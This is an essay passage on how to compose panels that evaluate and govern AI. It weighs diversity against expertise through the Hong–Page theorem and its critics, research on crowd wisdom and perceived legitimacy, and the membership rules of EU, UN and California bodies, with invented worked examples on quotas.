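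Romaniega constructs an example that shows the mechanism. Three solvers search four answers, ranked from *a* (the worst) to *d* (the best). Solver 1 can move only from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, Solver 2 only from *b* to *c*, and Solver 3 only from *a* to *b*. Solver 1 has the best average. If the group starts at *a*, Solver 1 reaches *b*, Solver 2 moves on to *c*, and Solver 1 finishes at *d*. The three together always find the best answer, while Solver 1 alone gets stuck at *b* if it starts at *a* or *b*. But a group without Solver 1 can never get from *c* to *d*, so the diverse group outperforms the best individual only by including that individual.

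### The dispute over the theorem

Landemore built a case for democracy on this result. She argues that if varied thinking matters more than individual ability, and nobody can foresee which problems a country will face, then the simplest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. She calls this the claim that numbers trump ability. A parallel argument for AI panels would favour drawing members by lot over searching for the most able people.

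In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, replied that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it and trivial once corrected. It is false because they left out the condition that no two answers have the same value. Without it, a solver can satisfy the diversity condition by moving from one answer to another that is no better, and the group may cycle among answers without ever reaching the best one.

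Thompson uses a die to explain why the corrected theorem is trivial. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with Solver 1 the best. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the best fifty results are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of Solver 1, which by assumption do no better than one copy. So the theorem compares a team that contains everybody with the best member working alone, and its assumptions already include that the whole team always succeeds and that the best member sometimes fails. An employer choosing 20 people from 1,000 applicants faces a different question, because the top 20 are 20 different people.

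The assumption is less strange for algorithms, because copies of a program repeat one another exactly. Thompson says that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, while ten humans probably won't.

She also objected to the simulation. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She argued that the experiment showed the value of randomness, which computer scientists have long used. She added that the measure only counts how often two lists of numbers differ, so one could as easily call it "hostility" and advise employers to hire people who dislike each other.

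Her critics answered some of these points. Page (2015) said that her counterexample broke his book's condition that some solvers can always find a better answer, but Romaniega found that the book's wording sets a weaker condition. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though he thought her point about randomness deserved attention. He proposed a rule for breaking ties between equally good answers. But as Romaniega notes, when no member can find the best answer, a tie-break only picks between two inferior ones. Assuming that somebody can always improve the answer does repair the theorem, though this builds the conclusion into the assumptions.

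The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson on randomness in a 2019 paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, say that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, so Thompson's replication with maximally diverse teams doesn't settle the matter. They also regard the simulation, not the theorem, as the main evidence for Hong and Page's claim, and their own replication supports the original finding in its original setting.

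Grim and colleagues object to the word "ability". On a completely random landscape, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers were only lucky. For example, every top solver on one landscape used the numbers 4 and 12, but neither number appears in the top lists on the next two. An expert, by contrast, can be expected to do well on new questions in her field. Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points have related heights and a good method carries over to similar problems. On these landscapes, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups, though the result also depends on how the members work together and how many methods are available.

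Most expertise relevant to AI evaluation probably carries over from one problem to the next. A virologist who can spot the fatal step in one recipe can usually spot it in another. Red-teaming may be closer to the random landscape, since a trick that worked on last year's model may fail on a patched one. A tester's past successes would then be a weaker guide to whom to hire.

Romaniega went further and proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. He allowed members to disagree, and gave the diverse group one member who makes one answer slightly worse. That group sometimes gets stuck when two members keep reversing each other's changes, and it settles for a poor answer. The group chosen for ability, whose members never make an answer worse, always reaches the best one. Romaniega uses the theorem to show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and doesn't claim that it describes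 real groups. The theorem also undermines Landemore's view that one more uninformed voice can delay a good decision but not spoil it. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

All these models assume that everybody agrees on which answers are better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* criticizes models of scientific research for the same assumption, because in them scientists with the same evidence never differ over the value of an approach. The assumption is reasonable in a search for a working exploit, but not on a panel deciding how harmful a joke is, where members may disagree about what counts as an improvement. A case for mixing such a panel therefore has to rest on something other than Hong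 and Page's theorem.

### From background to judgement

Diversity in the simulation means having different lists of numbers. The University of Michigan's announcement of the paper explained that diversity meant differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them, not necessarily differences of race, gender, age or life experience. Others have been less careful. Grim and colleagues list papers that cite the result as evidence that recruiting under-represented groups will improve research in computing, engineering and biomedicine. They also list a brief to the US Supreme Court that used it to support diversity in the armed forces. Applying the model to these policies requires assuming that people of different backgrounds also judge differently, and in a way that makes their errors cancel.

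Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, looked for the best make-up of a forecasting group whose members may be biased and whose errors may depend on the value they are forecasting. They found that in large groups, the diversity of the individual forecasts trades off linearly against the accuracy of the forecasters. A selector can therefore accept a less accurate forecaster who adds enough diversity, and the amount of diversity needed to make up for a given loss of accuracy stays the same however much of either the group already has. This diversity is measured in the forecasts, so a forecaster from another country who gives the same forecasts as everyone else adds none.

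In an earlier paper, the same team (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defined a crowd as wise if its expected error is smaller than that of an individual drawn from it. A simple average always meets this test when the individual is drawn at random, but it can fail when the draw favours some people, such as those with better records. There is always some weighting of the members, fixed in advance, that meets the test.

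In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018), the psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett tested whether background supplies the needed differences. They used simulations and surveys to compare small crowds of socially similar people with small mixed ones on numerical judgements. The social traits included gender, race, religion, interests and background. Averaging even a few people's answers improved on individual judgement, as earlier studies had found, but whether those people were alike or different mattered far less.

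According to de Oliveira and Nisbett, a mixed crowd is more accurate than a homogeneous one only if three conditions hold: people's social identity predicts their judgement, the effect is at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth.

An invented example shows why each condition matters. Suppose the true value is again 30. Members of group A overestimate it by a few points on average, members of group B underestimate it by the same amount, and individual estimates scatter around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10. A panel of six people from group A has an expected squared error of 16.7 from the scatter, plus the square of the group's bias. A panel of three people from each group has an expected squared error of only 16.7, because the biases cancel.

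If the two groups' averages are 2 points apart, which psychologists would call a small effect, the uniform panel's error is 17.7, and mixing the groups barely reduces it. If the averages are 5 points apart, a medium effect, the uniform panel's error is about 23, and mixing removes roughly a quarter of it. If they are 8 points apart, a large effect, mixing removes about half of the error.

If both groups instead overestimate, with averages of 34 and 38, the mixed panel's error is about 53, compared with 33 for six people from group A and 81 for six from group B. The mixed panel is no longer more accurate than the better group, but it protects a selector who can't tell which group is better from choosing only the worse one.

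In practice the first two conditions often fail. Nisbett said that the link between demographics and numerical judgement is often weak, which makes it hard to claim that a diverse crowd will always be wiser. The researchers didn't conclude that social background never affects judgement. *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, a poster on the same line of research, accepts that social diversity helps groups in some contexts.

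Before relying on demographic variety for accuracy, a selector can check whether the conditions hold. A tester's religion is unlikely to predict how well she estimates whether attack code will run, but where she grew up may well predict whether she recognises a local insult. If so, a mixed panel is more accurate because some members know what the others don't. The selector could also ask candidates whether they know the dialect, which is a better guide than their nationality.

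De Oliveira and Nisbett's result concerns separate answers combined statistically, but background may also change how people behave towards one another. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in South East Asia and North America, in which people traded in an artificial property market. Everyone received all the information needed to value the properties. The organisers tested each person's accuracy, then randomly assigned people to ethnically uniform or ethnically mixed groups. Each group sat together briefly before the market opened, then communicated only by buying and selling. In both places the mixed groups priced the properties more accurately and were less prone to bubbles.

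One explanation is that people in uniform groups trust each other's judgement too readily and copy mistakes they would otherwise question. If so, the benefit of mixed groups could extend to advisory bodies and standards committees, whose members hear each other's views before they decide. This benefit would not extend to raters who label replies alone, because they never see each other's answers and so cannot copy them.

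## The case that affected people should have a seat

Panels make value judgments, such as which harms count and how much risk to tolerate. One argument for seating patients, workers or members of insulted minorities is that technical skill gives nobody special authority over these judgments, and that the people who will live with the result have a claim to take part. This argument doesn't depend on their making the panel more accurate.

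### Choosing how much risk to accept

Technical skill alone cannot settle some decisions. In an invented example, a developer has to decide how cautious its chatbot should be with messages that mention suicide. In 10,000 test conversations, the strict setting lets through 5 dangerous replies and refuses 400 harmless requests, some of them from novelists, students and bereaved people. The loose setting lets through 20 dangerous replies and refuses 100 harmless requests. Moving from loose to strict prevents 15 dangerous replies but adds 300 needless refusals, or 20 for each dangerous reply prevented. The choice depends on whether one thinks a dangerous reply is worse than 20 needless refusals.

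Engineers can build a filter that lets through fewer dangerous replies and causes fewer needless refusals, and psychologists can estimate the effects of both. Somebody still has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one dangerous reply, and further testing won't settle that. A psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of suicidal patients may have thought harder about this than an ordinary user, which is a good reason to listen to her. But in her work she mostly sees people whom a dangerous reply would hurt, and seldom those whom a refusal would frustrate.

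EU institutions are supposed to make political choices themselves and leave only technical ones to standards committees. The European Commission gives the highest permissible exposure to a hazard as an example of a political choice, and the EU's law on recreational boats accordingly sets maximum noise levels in decibels. The AI Act is much vaguer. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper on European standards, examines a draft of the Act that required the risk remaining after precautions to be "acceptable" and the accuracy of a high-risk system to be "appropriate", with no figure for either.

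In interviews for the paper, members of JTC 21 said they avoid filling in these blanks. Ansgar Koene, who represents the British Standards Institution, said the working groups "dance around" what counts as appropriate accuracy because experts feel they "do not have the right" to define it. David Filip, who also leads a group on trustworthy AI at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), said a technical committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much loss of privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

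James Davenport, another British representative, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law specifies whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of each gender or match the proportions among the applicants. If 80 men and 20 women apply for ten places on a shortlist, five women should be on it under the first rule and two under the second. The programmer has to choose a rule, and the question of which is fair can't be settled by statistics.

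The Institute acknowledges that it interviewed only a few people. Still, these were committee members who could have gained influence by answering such questions, and they said they shouldn't answer them. Their reluctance leaves the choice to companies, because the committee's standards tell a company which steps to follow and document but let it decide how much risk is acceptable.

So far the argument shows only that experts have no special claim. A minister, a company or a lottery could make the choice instead of the people affected. Giving affected people a seat requires another premise, that those who bear the consequences of a decision should have some influence over it. This premise is most persuasive where people can't escape the consequences. A user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can stop using it, but a job applicant usually can't avoid the employer's software, and a worker can't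 easily avoid being monitored. The AI Act's high-risk uses include many such cases, in areas such as education, the management of workers and access to essential services.

### Authorisation, representation and experience

People who accept that premise still disagree about who should have a say. Some hold that rules binding everyone need authority from everyone, through elected lawmakers or perhaps members drawn by lot. Dewey wrote that a government of experts becomes an oligarchy run for the few if the masses have no chance to inform the experts of their needs. Under this view no group has a special claim, so a retired farmer who has never used a chatbot has as much claim as someone who uses one every day. A person who holds it could accept a committee made up entirely of engineers, provided that an elected parliament had already set the acceptable level of risk.

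Others want seats for the groups that AI systems harm, because a majority can vote for a system whose harms fall on a minority. EU law partly accepts this argument, requiring the European standards organisations to include bodies that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. Lawmakers drew up that list about a decade before the AI Act, when standards mostly concerned the health and safety of manufactured goods. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests adding groups concerned with subjects such as privacy, elections and education. Students, for example, have no guaranteed voice in a standard for AI in schools under the present list, although environmental organisations do.

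Another reason to include affected people is that living with a harm teaches things about it. In a group Koene chaired to write a standard on algorithmic bias at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, participants without computer science backgrounds suggested an annex on how cultural norms about bias differ, to help developers adjust their risk assessments. Those with social science backgrounds helped the group identify affected people beyond the legally protected categories. Koene said that lived experience can be the most valuable thing civil society members contribute. Adam Leon Smith of the British Standards Institution wanted the experience to fit the subject. He would welcome an expert on homelessness in work on a banking standard, but not necessarily an expert on voting rights. Some of these contributors were social scientists or advocates, who may know a great deal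 about a harm without having suffered it.

The appeal to experience is partly a claim about accuracy, so researchers could test it. If a committee could learn everything it needed by interviewing homeless people, the appeal would justify the interviews but not a seat. Someone who wants the seat as a matter of fairness would not accept interviews instead, because interviewees have no vote on what happens next. Similarly, developers value public red-teaming events for the failures they uncover, while some participants value them as a chance to discuss whether and how companies should use AI.

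### Objections to reserved seats

A panel of twelve might have room for one patient, and one patient can't speak for all patients. Some people with bipolar disorder might want a chatbot to tell them they sound manic, while others would find this insulting. Mark Brown, a political theorist who has surveyed the literature on citizen panels, found that organisers' claims about whom the members represent are often vague and conflict with one another. Organised groups disagree internally too. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who works in JTC 21 on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, said that national unions may want different things and that a uniform rule could leave some workers worse off. He therefore prefers standards that build in negotiation between employers and workers to standards that fix the outcome.

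How serious this is depends on why the member is there. A panel that wants to learn from patients' experience can recruit several patients with different histories, none of whom has to speak for the rest. A panel that wants patients' interests represented needs a member whom a patients' organisation has chosen and can replace. The trade union confederation, for example, collects the views of national unions before it takes a position. A single patient picked by the developer would serve neither purpose well.

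Critics who support participation worry more about seats that carry no power. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped to design the technology for their own workplaces. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies took up the method in the 1970s and 80s to make better office products faster and more cheaply. Involving users helped the companies do this, but the users who took part didn't have to benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

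Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much of AI development already depends on participation as work, such as labelling images or moderating posts, which people often do for little or no pay and without knowing how companies will use the results. Most paid raters on evaluation panels are in a similar position, since they apply someone else's definition of harm. Consultation brings people in for a workshop or a short project. In some cities, property developers must hold such workshops to get a building permit, and the experts who run them may ignore what residents say. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which both sides benefit and share what they know. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well, because companies want to sell one product everywhere without extra cost, while partnerships need attention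 in each new place. They recommend consent and pay for participation as work, and consultation designed for each setting. They argue from history and examples, and don't measure how often participation is a sham.

Groups like ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, can take part in European committees but can't vote. ANEC's Chiara Giovannini recalled that six years of contributions to one standard changed a single line. That is weak evidence that consumer groups lack influence, since Filip says even industry engineers are lucky if one to three lines of a finished standard are theirs. Another of Giovannini's examples is stronger evidence, because on her account the committee had the relevant facts and set them aside. It was setting maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, and ANEC brought evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the existing limits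 were unsafe. The industry members preferred to keep those limits, in Giovannini's view because safer materials cost more.

Supporters of reserved seats can accept most of this criticism and ask that the people in those seats also get a vote, pay, a place from the start of the work, and published reasons when the panel rejects their advice. A patients' group faces a harder choice when a company offers only an advisory role. If the group refuses, it denies the company a useful endorsement but gives up whatever influence it might have had. Giovannini thinks policymakers should either fund public-interest members far better or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

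Reserved seats may also go to whoever is best organised. Following the drafting of a European standard takes years of regular meetings, and few groups can spare the staff. Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen organisations that specialise in AI policy how to reword some ambiguous legal requirements, and got no response. Job applicants who never learn that software rejected them are even less likely to send a delegate.

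But business is already an organised group, and it can capture committees that have no other members. Giovannini described a European lift standard written mainly by representatives of five dominant manufacturers. They chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission declined to cite the standard because it failed to meet accessibility requirements. The case supports seating a rival interest, even if the rival has its own agenda. Drawing lay members by lot would keep organised groups from choosing them, but a small lottery tends to miss the people with most at stake. If 2 per cent of a population has an illness, a random panel of twelve will include nobody who has it about 78 per cent of the time.

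Finally, some critics say that regulators already get their authority from voters, who elect the parliament that passes the law, while a union or patients' group that rewrites the details in committee has won no election. Many of the JTC 21 members whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed leaned toward this view. Davenport saw little use in having civil society groups interpret the AI Act's vague terms when legislators had not defined them. These critics agree that how much risk to tolerate is a question of values, and dispute only who should answer it.

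Their objection is strong where lawmakers have answered the question, as they have for boat noise. But where lawmakers wrote only "acceptable", companies that no voter chose decide what that means. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore suggests that the Commission write some specifications itself, in addition to funding more civil society members. The objection is even weaker against a panel run by a company. Nobody elected OpenAI, and its views on emotional reliance affect people in countries whose voters have no say over the company.

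### Experts against juries

Supporters of inclusion often add the practical claim that people accept decisions more readily from a body with a wider range of members. Acceptance matters because institutions sometimes have to make unpopular decisions. After the US Supreme Court settled the disputed 2000 presidential election, the losing side complied quickly and the court's standing suffered no measurable damage.

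Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested the claim on 93 American Facebook users recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw four of nine posts about violence, hate speech or misinformation. The researchers had chosen the posts because an earlier group disagreed most about whether to remove them, except for one included by accident. They told participants that Facebook had removed each post or left it up, and that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of randomly chosen Facebook users. In fact, the researchers assigned both the decision and the decision-maker at random.

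Participants then answered five questions about each decision, on scales from 1 to 5, for a total between 5 and 25. They rated whether they were satisfied with the decision, whether the decision-maker was trustworthy and could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The researchers expected the juries to do best because of their democratic credentials, but the expert panels scored 1.7 points more than the juries and 1.8 more than the algorithms, and both differences were statistically significant. The expert panels' 1.0-point lead over the contractors was not statistically significant.

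At the end, participants named which of the four they found most and least trustworthy, and most and least impartial. Some columns add up to more than 100% because some people named more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
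| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

The most common complaints about juries were that members would impose their own views (30 per cent of participants) and that nobody would vet them properly (26 per cent). A quarter of participants valued the experts' training. Few gave independence from Facebook as a reason for trusting either body.

Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Each step on a five-point scale from disagreeing to agreeing added about 1.9 points to the total, more than the gap between experts and juries. The total was about 7.4 points higher for people who wholly agreed than for those who wholly disagreed. The effect was similar for all four decision-makers, so there is no sign that expert panels made people more willing to accept a decision they disliked.

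The study was small, and its participants were better educated than the American public. The "jury" was a random group of users, so the experiment compares experts with the general public, not with the people a post attacks. Some posts were racist, but only 3 per cent of participants were Black, and the statistical model accounted for gender and politics but not race.

### All-male and balanced bodies

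The evidence for inclusion comes mostly from experiments on gender and legislatures. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) summarises one of them. A representative sample of Americans read an invented newspaper article about a state legislative committee reviewing penalties for sexual harassment. The committee had either eight men or four men and four women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties. A separate group read about a committee deciding on penalties for mistreating farm animals. According to Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate*, more than 1,800 people took part across two surveys.

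Men and women, and supporters of both main parties, thought the process fairer, trusted the institution more and were readier to accept the result when the committee was balanced. This held whichever way the committee decided, and also when the decision was about farm animals rather than harassment. Views of the decision itself changed less. A balanced committee made a decision to lower the penalties for harassment seem more acceptable, but did not affect views of a decision to raise them or of the farm animal decisions.

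In *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2025), the same researchers asked whether gender balance has the same effect when a rule requires it. They surveyed over 17,000 people in 12 democracies in the Americas, Europe and Australasia. Respondents read a story about an eight-member city council that required certain workers to take training, either on sexual harassment or on the treatment of farm animals. In one version the council had eight men, in another it had four men and four women, and in a third it had four of each under a rule that every party must run equal numbers of male and female candidates. After removing respondents who had rushed or misread the story, the researchers analysed 13,274 responses.

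On average, respondents rated the balanced council clearly higher than the all-male one, even when a quota had produced the balance. They rated the quota council slightly below the one that was balanced without a quota, but the difference was often too small to distinguish from zero, especially in countries with demanding quotas. The countries that used quotas had done so for at least four election cycles, so a new rule reserving seats for patients on an AI panel might meet more suspicion.

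The wording of the survey probably exaggerates part of the effect. One of the questions about the process asked people to think about the council's gender composition before they judged its fairness, and in France, Australia and Norway the researchers used only that question to measure views of the process. The questions about the decision didn't mention the council's make-up, and the benefit of gender balance was smaller on those questions.

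People therefore rate experts above ordinary people picked at random, and a balanced body above one that visibly leaves out half the population. These results are compatible, because the women on the imagined councils held the same office as the men and nothing in the story suggested that they knew less. Facebook's users seem to have objected to members without training or vetting. That objection does not apply to a psychiatrist who has been a patient, or to a union official who has spent years on safety standards. A developer that cares about public acceptance would be unwise to replace its specialists with random users, and could also lose support if its specialists were all men. Neither team studied AI panels or made people choose between expertise and inclusion.

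The experiments on gender also support critics' worries about token seats. *All Male Panels?*, the journal article on the first experiment, reports that women's equal presence legitimises decisions that go against women's interests. *Americans don't like it when men and only men make decisions*, a 2017 Good Authority article by the same researchers, adds that when a committee lowered the penalties for harassment, a balanced membership raised men's agreement with the decision twice as much as women's. The researchers attribute this to women caring more about the issue and having firmer opinions of the outcome, so that the committee's composition swayed them less. If AI panels work in the same way, a developer could make a harmful decision look acceptable by appointing a few patients, and the people with the least at stake would be the most easily reassured.

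## Setting a bar for expertise and balancing above it

A selector who wants both skill and variety can set an expertise threshold and then choose for balance among the candidates who pass it. Supporters of this compromise say that every member will know enough to spot a serious fault, and that the members won't all come from the same laboratory. They also say the panel loses little skill this way, because differences in skill among well-qualified people are small and hard to measure.

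### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU used this method to choose the 60 experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel. They were appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose models such as those in ChatGPT. Its members help develop tests for models, advise on which models pose a "systemic risk" and can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert.

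The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They had to document expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model testing, cyber attacks or the measurement of computing power. They could not work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or models. The application consisted of a CV, a statement of up to two pages and a declaration of interests, with no test questions. The threshold therefore relied on the kind of credentials that did little to identify the most accurate people in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

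The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules on balance. The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It can depart from this if a country has no qualified applicant, or if following the rule would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The rule on gender is weaker. The Commission must aim for balance "to the extent possible", and prefers the under-represented gender only when candidates are equally qualified.

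On the European Commission's published list of members, EU and EEA nationals hold 49 seats, one more than the country rules require. All 27 member states have at least one seat, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. The other 11 members come from Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

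The guarantee of one seat per country therefore determined the nationality of 29 of the 60 members. Seven countries reached the cap, so the Commission may have turned away a fourth German or Italian with a stronger record than someone it appointed. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing how the Commission graded the applicants. Qualified applicants who were not appointed went onto a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave.

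The rules cover nationality but not where members trained or worked, so a panel of sixty people from 37 countries would comply even if they had all studied at the same few universities.

Most of the panel's work also involves far fewer than 60 people. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them by expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security concerns, with no rule on the nationality or gender of the three. If the AI Office obtains confidential documents from a developer for the task, only these three may read them. The full panel matters most when it votes. A qualified alert needs a majority of the members, which is 31 when every seat is filled, and a request for a developer's documents needs support from a third of them. The AI Office can then decline to act on the alert or refuse the request.

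The independence rule also has a gap. It covers an expert's own employment and contracts with AI providers but does not mention her employer's contracts with them, so a researcher whose laboratory is paid to evaluate a company's models might qualify. However, the declaration of interests asks whether an applicant's research organisation has received support from interested companies in the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations, so outsiders can see such ties.

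### A separate body for interests

The Scientific Panel has no seats for companies, unions or consumers, but the AI Act gives them a place on the Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission and the national governments' representatives on the European AI Board. *Article 67* of the Act requires that the Forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial half, small and larger firms. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. Two EU agencies, one for fundamental rights and one for cybersecurity, and three European standards organisations have permanent places.

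The Forum's leadership is balanced too. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs at its meeting in November 2026. One, a director at the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members. The other, the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company, represents the commercial members. By contrast, the Scientific Panel's chair and vice-chair don't represent any constituency.

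With two bodies, the EU doesn't have to ask one person to be both an impartial scientist and a delegate. A union official on the Forum can openly argue for workers, and a scientist on the Panel doesn't have to weigh her findings against an employer's interests. But their powers are unequal, because the Panel can issue an alert on its own initiative, while the Forum is meant to give opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them. The separation also assumes that the Panel's questions are technical. Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is a factual question, but deciding how much danger justifies an alert is partly a value judgement, and the people with a stake in that decision have no vote on it.

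The Forum has its own threshold for members, "recognised expertise in the field of AI", which a rights group with a technology team can meet more easily than an association of psychiatric patients. So people harmed by AI could struggle to get onto either body.

### Rules elsewhere

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the functions they perform. The Act sets no general expertise threshold. An agency that balances viewpoints has to decide which ones to include. This is more contentious than balancing nationalities, but it more directly addresses the differences that affect a committee's judgement.

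The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, resembles the EU's. Its 40 members are supposed to be experts, with a balance of regions and genders, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The EU's rules don't limit affiliation, so several colleagues from one institute could sit on its panel if they had different nationalities.

One version of SB 813, a California bill on organisations that assess AI systems, would have created a commission to write standards for AI audits, with seats reserved for different interests. A July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), lists seven seats: one each for a larger business, a smaller business, an academic expert in AI safety, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the attorney general. Legislators removed the commission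 in August, and the governor signed the amended bill in September.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. The agency must consider whether an organisation has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An organisation can take a fee from a company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The working groups that help with the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency need only consult unions and consumer groups "as appropriate", and they aren't guaranteed a place in the working groups.

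A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. The official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules on auditors' independence but no requirement that audit teams be balanced. Both laws regulate whole organisations, so each organisation decides who is on its teams.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that SB 813's threshold was too vague. An applicant doesn't have to show a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar assessments, accreditation or independently validated methods. The group opposed the whole bill, and successful applicants might assess its members, but its description of the text is accurate. The EU sets a firmer bar for its expert panels on medical devices. Applicants need a relevant university degree and at least ten years of experience, and the European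 Commission excludes anyone who falls short. Few people could meet a ten-year rule for today's general-purpose AI models, which are much newer than that.

### What a quota costs

An invented example shows how much skill a panel might lose through a country cap. A developer has six seats to fill and nine candidates, who have all answered 100 questions with known answers. The four from country A scored 95, 93, 92 and 90. The two from B scored 91 and 85, the two from C scored 88 and 80, and the only candidate from D scored 84.

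| Rule | Scores of the six members | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | A 95, A 93, A 92, B 91, A 90, C 88 | 91.5 |
| At most two per country | A 95, A 93, B 91, C 88, B 85, D 84 | 89.3 |

The cap replaces two members from A with the second candidate from B and the only one from D, which lowers the average by 2.2 points. The average member then gets 10.7 questions in 100 wrong instead of 8.5, or about a quarter more errors.

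Luck accounts for some of that gap. If a candidate would get 90 per cent of all such questions right, her score on a sample of 100 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. Four people sit on both panels, so only the other four scores affect the comparison, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is 3 × √4 / 6, or 1 point. The measured loss is about twice that, so it is probably not all luck. If the developer had relied on interview marks with an error of 6 or 7 points, the loss would be no bigger than its standard error.

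The real loss is also likely to be smaller than the measured one, because people with high scores tend to have been lucky as well as good. The nine scores have a variance of about 23.5, and a 3-point error accounts for 9 of that. Roughly 60 per cent of the spread therefore reflects real skill, and the expected real loss is about 1.3 points. Even if the loss on one panel is within the margin of error, a developer that capped a hundred panels in this way would lose some skill on average, which defenders of quotas sometimes overlook.

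The capped panel might make up for its members' lower accuracy if their errors are less correlated. After allowing for luck, its members make about 14 per cent more mistakes than the uncapped panel's. Suppose that their squared errors on numerical estimates are also 14 per cent higher, and that the errors of the uncapped panel's members correlate at 0.6 on average. By the formula for averaging estimates, the capped panel is then equally accurate only if its average correlation is about 0.5. But the cap only reduces the number of same-country pairs from six to two, out of 15 pairs in a panel of six. To bring the average down to 0.5, errors would have to correlate at about 0.82 between members from the same country and about 0.45 between members from different countries.

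Such a gap could exist among doctors who follow different national guidelines, but it is much less likely among AI researchers, who read the same papers and attend the same conferences wherever they live. A developer that caps the number of members from any one country will usually need another reason, such as the public's greater trust in balanced bodies. If it wants accuracy, it would do better to cap members from any one discipline or laboratory.

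### Ties and near misses

A tie-break like the EU's gender rule only matters when candidates tie. No two of the nine candidates have the same score, so a developer that ranked them to the nearest point would never use it. If the developer treated scores in the same five-point band as equal, the top five candidates would still get seats, but the 88 from C and the 85 from B would tie for the sixth, and gender could decide between them. The wider band is easier to defend statistically, since the standard error of the difference between those two scores is between 4 and 5 points. The EU's regulation doesn't define "equally qualified", so the effect of its gender rule depends on how finely the Commission grades.

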